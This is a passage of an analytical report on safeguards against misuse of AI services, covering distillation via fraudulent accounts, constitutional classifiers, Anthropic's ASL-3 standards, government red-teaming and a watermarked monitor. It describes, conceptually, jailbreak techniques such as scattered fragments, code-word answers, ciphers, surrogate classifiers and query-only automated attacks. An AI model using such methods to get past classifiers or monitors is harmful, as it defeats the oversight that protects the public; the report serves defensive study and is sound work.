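In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, copied abilities of its Claude models by training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic, the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. The companies bought access from resellers, who replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests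 from unrelated customers.

These figures come from Anthropic and concern its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. But Anthropic is in a good position to count accounts on its own service, even if outsiders can't check who was behind them.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, well over the 100 in Redwood's example. A bioterrorist might not be able to send as many, because these prompts mostly looked like ordinary requests for coding or data analysis and were suspicious only in their number and repetition. Still, the case shows that bans alone won't stop a well-funded attacker on a service where new accounts are easy to get.

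It also offers some support for monitoring. Anthropic says it noticed shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, traced some accounts to particular researchers, and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It responded with tools for detecting coordinated accounts and stricter checks on the account types fraudsters had exploited most, which were those for education, security research and start-ups. Detection across accounts can evidently work, but a company that notices a pattern only after millions of exchanges would be too late to stop someone who needs only 100 exchanges.

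### Identity checks

Redwood's biology service would require a passport or something similar for each account, so attackers could not easily buy accounts in bulk. An attacker banned five times would have needed five convincing identities, and each ban could start an investigation. Someone could still get through with a stolen or borrowed identity, so the company has to test its identity checks as seriously as its monitors.

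Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives another reason for checking who users are. Many questions are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A vaccine researcher might ask which parts of a virus are recognised by human antibodies, but so might someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system. A classifier that sees only the text has to infer the user's purpose from it, even though users can lie.

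Wybitul suggests leaving ordinary content open to everyone and reserving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity for people whose institution confirms they work there. This would also hinder attackers who split up their requests, since each part about advanced virology would require the same permission. The paper proposes a conceptual design but does not test it. Wybitul acknowledges that the design would reduce privacy, add friction for users and make access unequal, which would presumably affect independent researchers and people at small institutions most.

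An employer can confirm that a user has a reason to ask, but a dishonest employee has the same confirmation as an honest one. Redwood's passport check lets the police know whom to look for, though it doesn't establish why the user is asking. Neither check will deter someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't mind going to prison. The company may still stop that person if the ban and the investigation come before the attacker has enough help.

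Redwood thinks some kinds of misuse don't allow such strict checks. A company can't easily remove hacking skills from its main model, so it would have to monitor for cybercrime on its general service, where identity checks may be impractical and bans therefore weak. Redwood argues the company can tolerate more mistakes there because language models would contribute to cybercrime mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper. Keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping harmful queries below 100,000. Even if reviewers found only one in every thousand harmful queries, they would have seen about 100 by the time there were 100,000, enough for a rough estimate of the total. If the likely damage passed a set limit, the company could then require identification from everyone.

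## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards standard: designing for attackers with realistic access

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with safeguards related to Redwood Research's proposed biology service, and published which attackers they were designed to stop. The safeguards are meant to keep people with basic technical training from getting serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

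Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the protections for a model on what the model can do. At AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company must meet a deployment standard, which concerns people who misuse the model through Anthropic's service, and a security standard, which concerns people who try to steal its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied both standards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not established whether the model needed them but could no longer rule this out.

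### How the classifiers work

To build a constitutional classifier, developers first write a constitution, which lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemical weapons example that forbids purifying restricted chemicals but allows explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. The developers add translations, paraphrases and versions wrapped in known jailbreaks, and train the classifier on all of this and on harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

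The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other scored the model's answer after every token (a word or part of a word), predicting from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Claude alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that the developers had kept out of the training data, and Claude with classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The versions Anthropic activated in May 2025 initially covered only biological weapons.

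### The other layers

Anthropic expected people to get past the classifiers occasionally, so it added measures to find successful jailbreaks and fix the weaknesses they exploit. Slower, more capable classifiers review past conversations. They can spot jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed, but only after the user has read the answer. Outside companies search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a customer's account.

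Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing reward for people who report weaknesses, pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calculates that a skilled tester who earned the maximum for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. Anthropic also watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere, since a bounty is less effective if criminals pay more.

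When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and trains a new classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus one or two hours for evaluation and sometimes several days to deploy the new version. The process is slower than changing a cipher key but much faster than Cylance's usual six months between models.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training the classifier on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the share of harmless advanced biology questions it blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. The attackers wrote the later prompts long before the new classifier existed and could not adapt to it, so by the academic rule this was a test against old attacks. It shows that Anthropic can fix a known weakness quickly, but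 not how long a determined attacker would need to find another.

Some customers have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Anthropic exempts them from certain classifiers after checking that the organisation is legitimate, takes basic security measures and has kept to the usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on.

### What the red-teaming criterion requires

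Version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic followed in May 2025, sets seven criteria for the deployment standard. For the red-teaming criterion, tests must show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" would be very unlikely to consistently get information that makes them far more capable of causing a catastrophe than other available tools would.

A footnote leaves open the number of hours, the testers' level of access and the pass mark, but says the pass mark should depend partly on how well Anthropic monitors its service and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. It also says the tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the company releases the weights or lets untrusted users train the model further without moderation, because safeguards would then probably be easy to remove.

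The criterion therefore makes the whole argument depend on the weights staying secret, which is more careful than hoping that nobody has a copy. If the weights leaked, Anthropic could no longer rely on its earlier tests. But the criterion also depends heavily on what counts as "realistic" access. A company that sets the access level itself can choose one at which its system passes, so readers need to know what access the testers had. A fixed protocol would have been easier to check, though it might soon have been out of date.

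Anthropic gives more detail about the attackers. It assumes that they need dozens of queries over weeks or months, much as Redwood did, and that they therefore want a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the model's answers much worse. It considers seven ways in which they might get help:

| The attacker... | Anthropic relies mainly on... |
|---|---|
| uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | the classifiers, and finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly |
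| finds a universal jailbreak alone | other people finding and reporting it soon |
| buys a secret one | the small circle of likely buyers and the risk of detection |
| abuses a customer's exemption | vetting, and searches for stolen keys |
| steals the weights | the security standard |
| uses a stolen model that someone else offers | the security standard, and shutting the copy down |
| asks questions that look harmless | the classifiers |

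Anthropic considers the first the most important and the others unlikely. Its argument that the last is unlikely is the weakest, because it says only that it designed the classifiers to block such attempts. Brown and colleagues found that the pieces of a split-up request were harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks.

Anthropic expects publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which would still allow 37 to 73 days a year. An attacker who needed only 50 answers could collect them in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might draw up a dangerous plan quickly and carry it out without the model, but it left such cases out of its main analysis. It argues that a person who spends months on a weapon will run into new problems and benefit far more from repeated advice. This is plausible for laboratory work, but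 any reassurance also depends on the estimate of one day in five to ten being correct.

### Whom the security standard covers

The security standard should make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing the weights. Anthropic lists the attackers it has in mind and those it leaves out:

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
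| Terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new methods of attack |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

The policy excludes the strongest outside attackers because tests should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. It does not claim that Anthropic could keep them out. This reasoning works for a thief who keeps the model, but a state could also pass the model on to people who would gain a great deal from it. Anthropic thinks a stolen model is unlikely to become widely available without the company noticing and acting.

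The standard includes more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though these limits were still preliminary in May 2025. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which would leave time to notice the traffic.

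RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied what it would take to stop each class of thief. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and rated 38 ways of attacking a company to get at its weights. They then described five security levels, the first four of which are:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security, multi-factor login, encryption |
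| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that hinders copying, elite red teams |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into the hardware |

The fifth level should withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for those at the top two. These ratings are expert judgement, and the experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states.

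Anthropic's list of covered attackers roughly matches RAND's third level. But RAND counts insiders among the main dangers at that level and recommends hardening the software through which authorised staff use the weights. Anthropic's standard excludes the employees who have this access, although controls such as the second approval should hinder them too.

### Is the classifier itself an asset?

The two standards fit together well if the attacker wants the main model. Someone who steals it doesn't need to defeat the classifiers, because they can run it elsewhere and, as Anthropic notes, "bypass our monitoring and safeguards". According to RAND, running a stolen model requires only its architecture, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power that cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

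A copy of the classifier helps a different attacker, who cannot get the main model and has to send a jailbreak to the real service. This attacker could test attempts offline, as Skylight did with Cylance's program, and send only those that pass. The constitution would also help, because it shows what the developers wanted to allow and block. A good surrogate might work in place of either.

Neither standard lists any of these as an asset to protect. The security standard concerns "model weights", and Anthropic mentions in passing that its wider security programme also protects other intellectual property. A classifier has weights too, so the same controls may well apply to it, but outsiders cannot tell from the documents whether they do. RAND's study does not settle this, because it covers only the weights of the most advanced models.

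A limit on outgoing data protects a terabyte file much better than it protects a smaller classifier, and it hardly protects a constitution, whose rules may fit on a few pages. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which many engineers need to know and any of them could disclose from memory. Based on the published documents, Anthropic appears to enforce the secrecy of the main weights, but it is unclear whether it enforces the secrecy of the constitution or merely assumes it.

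RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. These cases are evidence that weights leak, but they involved main models rather than safeguards, so they are little help in estimating how often a classifier would leak.

An attacker can also start from what Anthropic has published. Sharma and colleagues describe the training method and print a complete constitution for chemical weapons, though they omit some details "to preserve system security". Anthropic also keeps its detailed threat models internal. Someone with an open-weight model could follow the recipe to train a surrogate, as Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker would. Nobody can tell from the published tests how well attacks on the surrogate would transfer to the real classifier. Anthropic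 could find out by having one red team practise on the real classifier, another on a surrogate and a third only on the service.

### The first human tests

Before activating the safeguards, Anthropic tested an early version with outside red-teamers. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They looked for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give. Anthropic explained how the system was built and, for most of the programme, told the red-teamers which answers had counted and let them try again.

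Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the grading required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. In many of the best reports, participants had exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were almost harmless or by getting very long answers from the model. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised a flag.

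The result is weak evidence of how a usable product would perform, because this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later classifier, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, did well in automated tests, but the participants had never attacked it.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a real project. They assume that an unguarded model gives its user a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one, which leads to success half the time, in the remaining 40%. The chance per step is then

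0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

A 50-step project would succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, without classifiers, and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with them. The classifiers would therefore reduce the chance of success by a factor of about 36,000, which Sharma and colleagues describe as roughly five orders of magnitude.

They stress that the model is only an illustration and mention that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking again. If the attacker notices each failure and gets one independent second try, the chance of success becomes 88% without the classifiers and 6.6% with them, a reduction by a factor of only 13. The number of tries matters as much here as it did for Redwood's monitors, except that here extra tries help the attacker.

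A public challenge followed, in which participants tried to get a less restrictive system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after they had succeeded on seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours. Participants also received feedback from the grading program. A real attacker would lack this feedback, and an amateur often can't tell whether an answer about chemistry is correct.

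These figures are the kind of work estimate that Saltzer and Schroeder asked for, but they concern earlier classifiers. Anthropic warns that the production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to evade. Fifty hours is also not much for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. Requiring that much work helps mainly by keeping out casual attackers and giving the company time to notice attempts.

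A model may still give poor answers after a successful jailbreak. In a small trial, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

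### The January 2026 redesign

Further testing revealed two types of attack that worked against the pair of classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless text, such as a long computer program, and has the model put them together. In the other, the attacker has the model answer in code words, so that someone who sees only the answer cannot understand it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions under two such attacks. Its score dropped from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They worried that this large difference meant attackers could find versions that weakened the model less.

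They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. They then put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it and sent on only the suspicious conversations. In the final design, this first stage is a linear probe, a logistic regression like some of the models that Tramèr and colleagues copied. Its inputs are activations, the numbers that Claude computes internally as it processes text. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

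During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of messages to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05%, so about 50 in every 100,000 messages would be refused. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as checking only whether the subject is sensitive, such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues use the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. Copying its probe would take 188,417 queries, at one query per unknown. But the attacker must be able to choose the activations freely and see the exact score, and a user who types text and gets refusals can do neither.

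The redesign also makes a stolen safeguard less useful. A probe of this size would fit in a file under half a megabyte, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect it. But a thief cannot run it without Claude's activations, which require the main model's weights, and anyone who has those weights does not need a jailbreak. The separate classifier is still worth stealing. An attacker who practised on it would still have to guess the probe's share of the decision, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They do not present this as protection against theft, but it may be one of the design's main advantages.

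For the human tests, they defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% |
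| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is beyond doubt, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the two-stage one, testers would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were only as good as the original pair, the chance would be about 12%. The testers and questions also differed somewhat between the programmes.

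In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this system the most robust approach the company has tested. The table supports that description, but only for robustness against the people who took part.

The testers had more access than an ordinary user but less than someone who had stolen the classifiers. They received sample questions with the grading criteria and sent an average of 114 queries an hour. That average covers only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a rate that should get a real attacker's account noticed quickly. The testers could not practise on a copy of the classifiers, and most had no reason to continue except a reward of up to $35,000.

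No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government institutes in Britain and the US were among those who tested various versions. Skilled people with automated tools are a realistic threat, so a bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is not enough to meet the criterion.

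## Government testers of AI classifiers: more access than an attacker would have

The bug bounty participants who attacked Anthropic's classifiers saw roughly what a customer sees, plus some sample questions and the grading criteria. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw much more. Both test AI models under voluntary agreements with the developers, often before release.

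A company that designs its safeguards for attackers with realistic access may still give testers documents that no attacker should have, mainly because testers have little time. A government team may have a few weeks, while the people who might attack the released service have months or years between them, and only one of them has to succeed. If privileged access makes a tester ten times as fast, 300 hours of testing are equivalent to about 3,000 hours of work by outsiders. Ten is only an example, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure in its account of the tests. Giving testers this access also prepares the company for leaks. If someone later publishes the classifier's rules, the company will already know how the classifier performs against people who have read them.

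### What Anthropic shared

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the two bodies received for their tests of constitutional classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1:

| What the testers received | What it saves them |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Waiting for the release before they can start |
| Models with no safeguards, some safeguards or all of them | Having to defeat every layer at once |
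| Architecture documents and known weaknesses | Working out the design by trial and error, or rediscovering old attacks |
| Policy text, including specific prohibited requests | Wasting queries on questions that the classifier should allow |
| Live classifier scores | Guessing whether a failed attempt came close |

The unprotected models also help testers grade jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers is of little use if it garbles the model's answers, and testers can measure how much it does so by comparing them with the unprotected model's answers.

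Scores help testers the same way they helped people attacking spam filters, by showing which of two blocked wordings came closer to getting through.

The testers found weaknesses to a few broad kinds of attack: hidden instructions that mislead the classifier, requests disguised with ciphers or other encodings, and requests split into harmless-looking fragments. They also built systems that improve an attack automatically. Anthropic could patch some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards. The redesign that Anthropic published in January 2026 dealt with similar attacks.

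### What OpenAI and Google shared

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed and internal policy guidance, much as it did from Anthropic. It could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitors, the reasoning that a monitor model writes out before its verdict. This reasoning may show why a message was blocked, while a classifier's score shows only how confident it is. During the tests, OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and its system for banning accounts. It acknowledges that real attackers would not have these advantages. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both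 companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Testers who examined only the classifiers would have missed these gaps.

OpenAI says that by the end of this period, anyone developing a universal attack needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so monitoring would probably have led to a ban. This inference is reasonable, but because bans were switched off, the tests could not show how soon a ban would have come or whether the attacker could have continued from another account.

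In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on a different danger, that an outsider could take control of someone else's agent. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the architecture, and CAISI later attacked the released product. It found two software flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

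In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release, that AISI could again read the monitor's reasoning, had the exact wording of the policies, and saw the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private organisations, which could see the blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards.

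Google has described its arrangements in more general terms. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a research partnership under which it shares "proprietary models, data and ideas" with AISI. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says that the agreement builds on their existing work on model testing. This wording does not make clear whether AISI sees the scores or rules of Google's classifiers. Fortune (2025) raised the concern that a closer research partnership might make AISI less objective when testing Google's models.

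In the US, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but does not name them. The same day, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

A tester who receives an unprotected model may not be testing safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, distinguishes a model, the trained network, from a system, which also includes the safety filters and the rest of the product. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, AISI ran one of the GPT-5.6 models with its cyber classifiers disabled to measure what the model itself could do. Such a test estimates how much help someone could get after defeating the classifiers, but not how hard defeating them would be.

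### An attack that needed only block-or-allow answers

AISI has also attacked classifiers with much less information. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated method defeated Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 when it could see only whether each query was blocked. Each attack took hundreds of thousands of queries and cost a few hundred dollars. Withholding a classifier's scores is therefore not enough to stop an automated attack, even when the classifier is strong.

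AISI adds three qualifications:

- The method took months of research and development. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.
- AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. It says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.
- Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and less time to develop an attack.

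The few hundred dollars pays for running the finished program and does not include the months of expert work needed to develop it. But if the program became public, other people could run it without repeating that work, which is a good reason for AISI's decision to withhold the code, the attack text and some details of the algorithm.

The second matters most to a defender who relies on enforcement. If an attack took 500,000 queries and only one in a hundred were flagged, the attacker would get 5,000 flags and, at seven flags per account, use up more than 700 accounts. Few people could obtain that many, though the resellers in Anthropic's distillation case could have.

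The third qualification matters less than it may seem to. A terrorist with basic technical training could not have developed this method, but might be able to use a jailbreak that a skilled person had developed and posted online. In Anthropic's own threat model, publicly known universal jailbreaks are the most important route to misuse. The company confirmed that AISI's attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

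### Batch-level monitoring

AISI thinks it may be very difficult to defend against this kind of attack just by improving the classifiers. It recommends batch-level monitoring, in which the company looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Both companies have also developed measures against this particular method.

Whether the company notices an attack depends heavily on how it groups the interactions. Suppose a service handles 100 million messages a day, and an attacker sends 500,000 queries over 30 days. That is about 17,000 a day, or one message in 6,000, which nobody would notice in the total traffic. The company would almost certainly notice that many from one account. If the attacker used 1,000 accounts, each would send about 17 a day, like an ordinary user, and the company would have to connect the accounts through similar wording, timing or payment details.

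Grouping by account also fails when one account serves many people. A business that builds an app on an OpenAI model may send the messages of thousands of users through a single account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. If a business leaves out the identifier, OpenAI will find it harder to tell one persistent attacker from many curious users.

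Batch-level monitoring is less useful against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only a few dozen answers. AISI therefore recommends it as one of several layers, and warns against relying on any single layer that an attacker can practise against directly.

### Levels of access to layered safeguards

The tests described so far gave the attacker very different amounts of access. In rough order, from least to most:

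| What the attacker can see or change | Who had this access |
|---|---|
| Answers and blocks, with bans in force | Ordinary users |
| Answers and blocks, without bans | AISI in the February 2026 attack |
| The stage at which the system blocked a request | Private testers of GPT-6 Astra |
| Classifier labels, policy text and the monitor's reasoning | AISI in the GPT-5.6 tests |
| Versions with some or all safeguards removed | CAISI and AISI at Anthropic, AISI at OpenAI in 2025 |
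| The weights of the classifiers | Nobody, according to the two companies' lists |

Information about the separate stages can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a request has to get past three safeguards, and the attacker has 100 tricks for each, of which one works. An attacker who learns only that the request failed may have to try all one million (100³) combinations. If the system reveals which safeguard blocked the request, the attacker can get past them one at a time, in at most 300 attempts. Real tricks interfere with one another, and some work on several safeguards at once, so the reduction could be much smaller.

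Outside researchers can rarely measure how much protection a company's own system gets from keeping information hidden. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, in *STACK*, found little earlier work on attacking layered safeguards, so they built an open-source version and attacked that. On an open system, researchers can measure this protection by running the same attack with and without a view of each layer.

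### What failures and passes show

A jailbreak found by privileged testers is a real weakness, even if an outsider would not have found it. The testers may have needed to read the monitor's reasoning to find the jailbreak, but anyone may be able to use it afterwards from an ordinary account. A single leak or one lucky outsider could therefore make it available to everybody. The company has a stronger case for objecting that real attackers lack the testers' access if the attack worked only because a safeguard was switched off. The testers should then try the attack again on the complete system.

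OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch. AISI often developed them within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expects that more testing would turn up similar ones. These results do not show how long an outsider would need to develop one, since AISI had so much help.

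They show that a developer can conclude little from its own measurements. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI's monitoring system had a recall of 80.6% for cyber misuse. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its repairs reduced the success rate of the best one from 10% to zero, but that result applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI had other attacks.

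A pass is strong evidence because the testers had advantages that attackers lack, but its strength depends on how often the same testers find weaknesses that are there. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new safeguard has a serious weakness. If the testers would find it half the time, a pass reduces that chance only to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 82%

If better access lets them find it nine times out of ten, a pass reduces it to

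0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 47%

Privileged access thus makes a pass much more informative, though still far from proof. The starting figure of 90% is an assumption, but a plausible one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red team, Davies said that the team had broken every model it had tested. The work was getting harder, however. One model took about ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours.

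The private testers of GPT-6 Astra reported a pass, having found no jailbreak that both enabled forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own red team, which could read the model's chain of thought and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The private testers may have missed these jailbreaks because they had less access than the red team, or because they attacked a version that OpenAI had already repaired. Their pass is good evidence about what outsiders with even less access could do, but weaker evidence about what a better-informed attacker could do.

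A pass in one subject is also weak evidence that a model's safeguards will hold in another. Davies reported that AISI needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other harmful subjects. He attributed the difference to the companies' targeted investment in biology.

Passing or failing AISI's tests doesn't show how often people misuse a system in practice, because AISI's staff attack systems as part of their job and continue after hundreds of refusals. A company can estimate the rate of real misuse only from activity on its own service.

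### What a test report should disclose

Someone who reads that testers "found a universal jailbreak", or failed to find one, needs to know at least the following:

- which version and configuration the testers attacked, and in which subjects
- what they could see and switch off, and whether the finished attack also worked from an ordinary account
- how many queries they sent, how many of these drew flags, and how many hours of expert work they spent, including earlier work on their methods
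- whether bans and human review were active, and if not, when the company would have closed the account
- what counted as success, and how much worse the jailbreak made the model's answers

The version tested matters because developers keep changing their safeguards during a test. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how effective the final configuration was. The published result therefore covers only safeguards that OpenAI has since changed.

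AISI's February 2026 post covers this list well. It gives the number of queries, the cost and the amount of expert work, and it says that the accounts were exempt from bans, but it does not say how many queries were flagged. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 tests describes AISI's access in detail but does not give the number of queries or say whether bans applied.

The companies could fill the largest gap with a second test. After privileged testers have found a jailbreak, another skilled team could look for one using ordinary accounts, with bans in force and no inside information. The difference in time, queries and lost accounts would show how much protection the secrecy and the bans provided.

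## A 2026 monitor in which only a key has to stay secret

AISI's attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers needed only to see which requests were blocked. A monitor that reports silently to the company hides this information, but an attacker who knows how the monitor works can build a surrogate and practise on that. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to make this practice much less useful by building a random key into the monitor. They published their paper in March as *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* and have since revised it as *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*. Their design follows Kerckhoffs's principle in that the attacker may know everything about the monitor except the key.

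### The threat model

The company runs a model M_k and a detector D_k, which both depend on a secret key *k*. For a prompt π and a response *x*, D_k(π, x) is 1 if the detector flags the exchange and 0 if it does not. The attacker

- knows the base model from which the company made M_k, the monitoring algorithm and the way the company draws its keys
- can send any number of prompts π₁, π₂ and so on, and read the responses x₁, x₂ and so on
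- does not know *k*, and sees neither the model's internals nor the detector's verdicts.

If x_t is the first harmful response, the attacker wins when

D_k(π_t, x_t) = 0

In the March version, the attacker lost if the detector flagged any query, even a harmless one. This rule makes the monitor look better than it is, because false positives count against the attacker. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would flag 63% of people who sent 100 harmless messages.

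The threat model allows the attacker more queries than a real service would and assumes that no other filter is in place. It is much more restrictive about verdicts, since the attacker never learns which prompts the monitor flagged.

### How the key enters the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for the token, its activations. One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions, whose direction partly reflects what the text is about. The company adds a watermark, a hidden signal that only someone with the key can detect, as follows:

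1. It draws a random direction *w* in this space, using *k* as the starting value for the random numbers.
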